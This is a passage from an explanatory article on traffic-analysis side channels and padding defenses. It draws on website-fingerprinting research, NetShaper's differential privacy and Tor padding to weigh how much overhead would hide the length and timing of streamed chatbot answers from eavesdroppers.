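which is above zero. In one of the paper's examples, ρ is 0.8, Δ is 1 and LC is 0.2. The guaranteed leak is then only 0.04 bits, but that is enough for the best possible classifier to be right at least 62% of the time.

McDonald and Bar Or showed that the second condition holds for chatbots, since topics can be distinguished in encrypted traffic only if they already differed before encryption. A defender can break only the fifth condition. Liu and colleagues conclude that leaks are inevitable in any system that puts efficiency first, because such a system can make only limited changes to its traffic. But the theorem applies only if those changes are too small to close the gap, and the overhead needed to close it depends on the application.

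Hiding text traffic can require little overhead. Suppose one answer takes 400 equal-sized, evenly spaced events and another takes 500. If distance means the number of events added, the theorem guarantees a leak only while the defense adds fewer than 50 events per answer on average. A server can make the two streams identical by adding 100 dummy events, about 30 kilobytes of data, to the shorter answer. Liu and colleagues argue that forcing all applications to send at the same rate would make them useless, but their main example is video alongside web browsing, a much harder pair to disguise than two pieces of text.

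### Putting a price on each class

A second paper by the same researchers, Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Inevitability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage in the Multi-Class Setting*, extends the theorem to many classes and adds a defender with a budget. For each class *i*, let Δᵢ be the difference between its average and the average of all the others. The class has a critical cost,

Bᵢ* = (Δᵢ − 2LC) / 2L

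where *C* now covers only the changes made after the defense. If a defense changes every class's traffic by less than Bᵢ*, an observer can still distinguish class *i* from the rest to some degree. As the budget grows, the guarantee disappears for one class after another, starting with the least distinctive.

Liu and colleagues checked this for three defenses, using recordings of visits to 95 websites. FRONT adds dummy packets mostly near the start of a page load, WTF-PAD fills unusual gaps between packets with dummies, and TrafficSliver splits the traffic across several routes.

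| Defense | Measured leak | Sites the theorem covers | Measured leak ÷ theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 bits | 95 | 15 |
| FRONT | 0.45 bits | 7 | 122 |
| WTF-PAD | 0.59 bits | 1 | 23,000 |
| TrafficSliver | 0.48 bits | 0 | No minimum |

Every defense left a measurable leak, even TrafficSliver, for which the theorem no longer implies any leak. The measurements understate the leaks because they use only three summary features of each visit. The theorem can therefore show that a defense adds too little overhead, but not that it adds enough. The calculations also assume ideal values for *C* and ρ, and the researchers describe the results as a stress test rather than a certificate. Overhead is measured as a distance between traffic features, which a provider cannot convert directly into kilobytes or seconds.

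### A stricter test

Mutual information is an average over everything that users might ask. Soleimani and colleagues define security for language-model services using the cryptographic idea of indistinguishability. In the usual test, the eavesdropper chooses two inputs, the service secretly processes one of them, and the eavesdropper tries to tell which one from the result. The service passes if no practical eavesdropper does noticeably better than random guessing.

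This is hard to achieve because the eavesdropper can pick the two prompts that are easiest to tell apart, such as a question with a one-word answer and a request for a long essay. Rounding to 13 size classes fails because those two answers fall into different classes. To pass, a service would have to make every answer look like the longest one it allows.

Soleimani and colleagues used their attack to show that real services with streaming APIs are insecure by their definition. They also found that defenses that hide more of the side channel make the service less responsive or use more bandwidth.

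### NetShaper's guarantee

*Differential privacy* replaces perfect indistinguishability with an adjustable amount. It requires that for any two similar inputs, *d* and *d′*, and any set *R* of possible outputs,

P(output from d is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(output from d′ is in R) + δ

A small ε means that the two inputs produce any given output with nearly the same probability, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The guarantee holds whatever else the eavesdropper knows, including how the defense works.

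*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) applied this to network traffic. Outgoing data waits in a queue. At regular intervals, NetShaper measures the queue, adds random noise to the measurement and sends that many bytes. It adds dummy bytes if the noisy number is larger than the queue, and leaves some data for the next interval if the number is smaller. NetShaper discards data that has waited too long, which stops differences between two streams from building up in the queue.

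Two streams count as similar if they never differ by more than a chosen number of bytes within a chosen window of time. The guarantee weakens as a stream goes on, because the eavesdropper gets another noisy measurement in every interval. In an example from Sabzi and colleagues, ε is 1 for five seconds of video, so the probability of a given observation can differ between similar streams by a factor of about 2.7. After five minutes ε is 8.9, a factor of roughly 7,500, and after an hour it is 38.8.

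In practice, much less noise was enough. Without a defense, the researchers' classifier identified which of 40 videos someone was watching 99% of the time. NetShaper defeated it with ε set at 200, which the researchers acknowledge is too large to be meaningful in theory. So they chose the noise to suit current attacks, and at that setting the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against better ones.

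Text needs far less noise than video, because the noise grows with the difference it must hide. Sabzi and colleagues allowed video streams to differ by 2.5 megabytes. By their formula, with δ at one in a million, an ε of 1 for each interval requires noise with a standard deviation of about 13 megabytes. A model writing 50 tokens a second produces about 225 bytes of text a second, and hiding a difference of that size requires noise with a standard deviation of only about 1.2 kilobytes. That is still much larger than the few dozen bytes in the queue. About half the time the noise would be negative and NetShaper would send nothing, so text would appear in irregular jumps. NetShaper's rule about discarding old data also suits text badly, since a reader would notice a missing sentence.

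Installation is a bigger obstacle. NetShaper needs equipment or software at both ends of the connection, because the far end has to remove the dummy bytes, so a provider cannot deploy it alone as it could a padding field. Sabzi and colleagues put it in a box at the edge of each organization's network, where it can protect many applications and spread the overhead of the noise among them. The eavesdropper must not be able to observe the link between each application and its box. This set-up could suit a hospital that buys access to a model and can agree on the arrangement with the provider. Someone on café Wi-Fi would have to run one end on their laptop, for example in a VPN app.

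### Why cheap web defenses failed

Website fingerprinting means inferring which pages someone visits from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (Juarez, Imani and colleagues, 2015) describes an eavesdropper who records visits to many pages in advance, then looks for a match with the person's traffic.

In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012), Dyer, Coull and colleagues tested nine defenses against seven classifiers. The table gives results for one of the strongest classifiers, which had to pick the right page out of 128. Random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time.

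| Defense | Extra data | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.2% |
| Round each packet up to a multiple of 128 bytes | 3.4% | 96.8% |
| Add one random amount to every packet in a session | 7.1% | 90.6% |
| Round each packet up to a power of two | 10.3% | 96.6% |
| Imitate another page's packet sizes at the lowest cost (traffic morphing) | 49.8% | 88.7% |
| Pad every packet to the maximum size | 58.1% | 89.8% |
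| Draw packet sizes from another page's (direct target sampling) | 66.5% | 81.8% |

Defenses that added more data did not reliably protect users better. Padding every packet to the maximum size added eight times as much data as choosing one random padding amount per session, but protected users about equally well.

These defenses disguised individual packets but left the totals almost unchanged. A classifier given only the number of bytes sent in each direction picked the right page out of two 98% of the time, and out of 128 pages 41% of the time. A classifier given only the page's load time picked correctly between two pages 82% of the time.

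Counting the possible packet sizes helps explain why rounding each packet did so little. Rounding to powers of two leaves about six possible sizes, or 2.6 bits per packet. The median page in this collection had 256 packets, so their sizes could leak up to about 660 bits, while identifying one page out of 128 takes only 7. Rounding each part of a total separately therefore doesn't limit the leak the way rounding the total once does, unless all the parts end up the same size and their number is hidden too.

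Dyer and colleagues then tried a deliberately wasteful defense called BuFLO, which sends packets of one size at a constant rate for a minimum time. It cut the attack's accuracy to 5% while sending more than 400% extra data. When the minimum time was too short to hide the total duration and size of longer pages, the attack was still right 27% of the time.

All of these tests favored the eavesdropper, who had a complete list of the possible pages and clean recordings. Juarez and colleagues criticized such tests as unrealistic and designed WTF-PAD to be light enough for real use. They reported that the attack's precision was 1% when users could visit pages outside the eavesdropper's list. But Liu and colleagues cite later deep-learning attacks that reach more than 90% accuracy against WTF-PAD and FRONT, so a light defense that works against current classifiers may fail against later ones.

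### Defenses inside the web page

Most of these defenses work on packets, so using them means changing network software. In 2017 Cherubin, Hayes and Juarez proposed two that work in the application. ALPaCA runs on the web server, where it pads the files that make up a page and adds references to fake ones, which an ordinary browser downloads like any other content. LLaMA runs in the browser, where it delays some requests and sends extra ones. Both therefore increase the amount of data transferred, and LLaMA also adds delay.

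These defenses are the most similar to a chatbot's padding fields and dummy events, and their overhead was not especially low. *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a version of ALPaCA for HTTP/2 that pads data and pushes fake files to the browser. This version needed fairly aggressive padding to give substantial protection.

Defending traffic in the application does have an advantage, since only the application knows what a page contains. *You get PADDING, everybody gets PADDING! You get privacy?* (2022) confirms that padding in the network layer does little to hide a page's overall traffic pattern over QUIC, as Dyer and colleagues found for older protocols. It then explores defenses that use knowledge of the page's files to decide where to add padding.

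### What Tor deployed

Tor has a stronger reason than most services to hide traffic patterns, yet it has deployed only limited defenses. It sends data in fixed-size cells, much like a chatbot that pads every event to the same length, but this is not enough by itself to hide which site someone visits. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Li, Guo and Hopper that measured a leak of about 6.6 bits from visits to 100 websites over Tor, close to the 6.64 bits needed to identify the site perfectly.

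Tor also has a framework for adding dummy traffic, based on WTF-PAD. *Tor circuit fingerprinting defenses using adaptive padding* (2021) presents the deployed framework and reports that it can protect people who use onion services, which are sites hosted inside Tor. The padding disguises the fact that someone is connecting to an onion service, and it adds no delay. This is a much smaller task than hiding which page someone reads, because the padding only has to hide one yes-or-no fact about the start of a connection.

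The usual complaint about stronger defenses is still their overhead. Tamaraw, a successor to BuFLO, increased data by 135% and delay by 78% on the real Tor network, according to figures that Liu and colleagues cite. *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (2026) still describes existing defenses as weak, wasteful or hard to deploy. Its own system, Securitas, splits packets and inserts dummy packets inside network equipment. Securitas used about 43 times less bandwidth than earlier defenses and cut the accuracy of attacks by 96% in the best case. The record of earlier web defenses suggests waiting to see how it performs against attacks designed to defeat it.

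### From web pages to streamed text

Padding each event in a streamed answer does not hide how many events there are, just as padding each packet of web traffic does not hide the total number of packets. Attacks also keep improving, as they did against earlier web defenses.

The lesson about overhead from web defenses mostly does not carry over to streamed AI answers. A browser loads a whole page as fast as the network can deliver it, so sending at a constant rate means either slowing the page down or reserving far more capacity than most pages need. The median page that Dyer and colleagues studied was 236 kilobytes and took 3.6 seconds to load. A language model produces text slowly and fairly evenly, and people read it more slowly still. With the paced 296-byte events described earlier, sent ten times a second, a server could make every answer look 4,096 tokens long by sending for 82 seconds.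 That comes to about 243 kilobytes, slightly more than the median web page.

Dyer and colleagues expected such exceptions and suggested that some defenses might work very well for internet phone calls because of how the application behaves. Streamed text resembles a call more than a web page. The remaining difficulty is that users will not wait 82 seconds before asking the next question, so the client would have to disguise when it sends one, for example by sending small padded messages to the server at a steady rate.

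Agent traffic poses the same problem as web traffic, because agents upload files in sudden bursts and need the reply at once. The bug-fixing agent described earlier sent requests of 4, 34 and 36 kilobytes. Rounding each up to a power of two would make the last two look alike, at about 66 kilobytes each, but the first would still be obviously smaller. Padmé would add less than a kilobyte to each request, but an eavesdropper could still tell all three apart.
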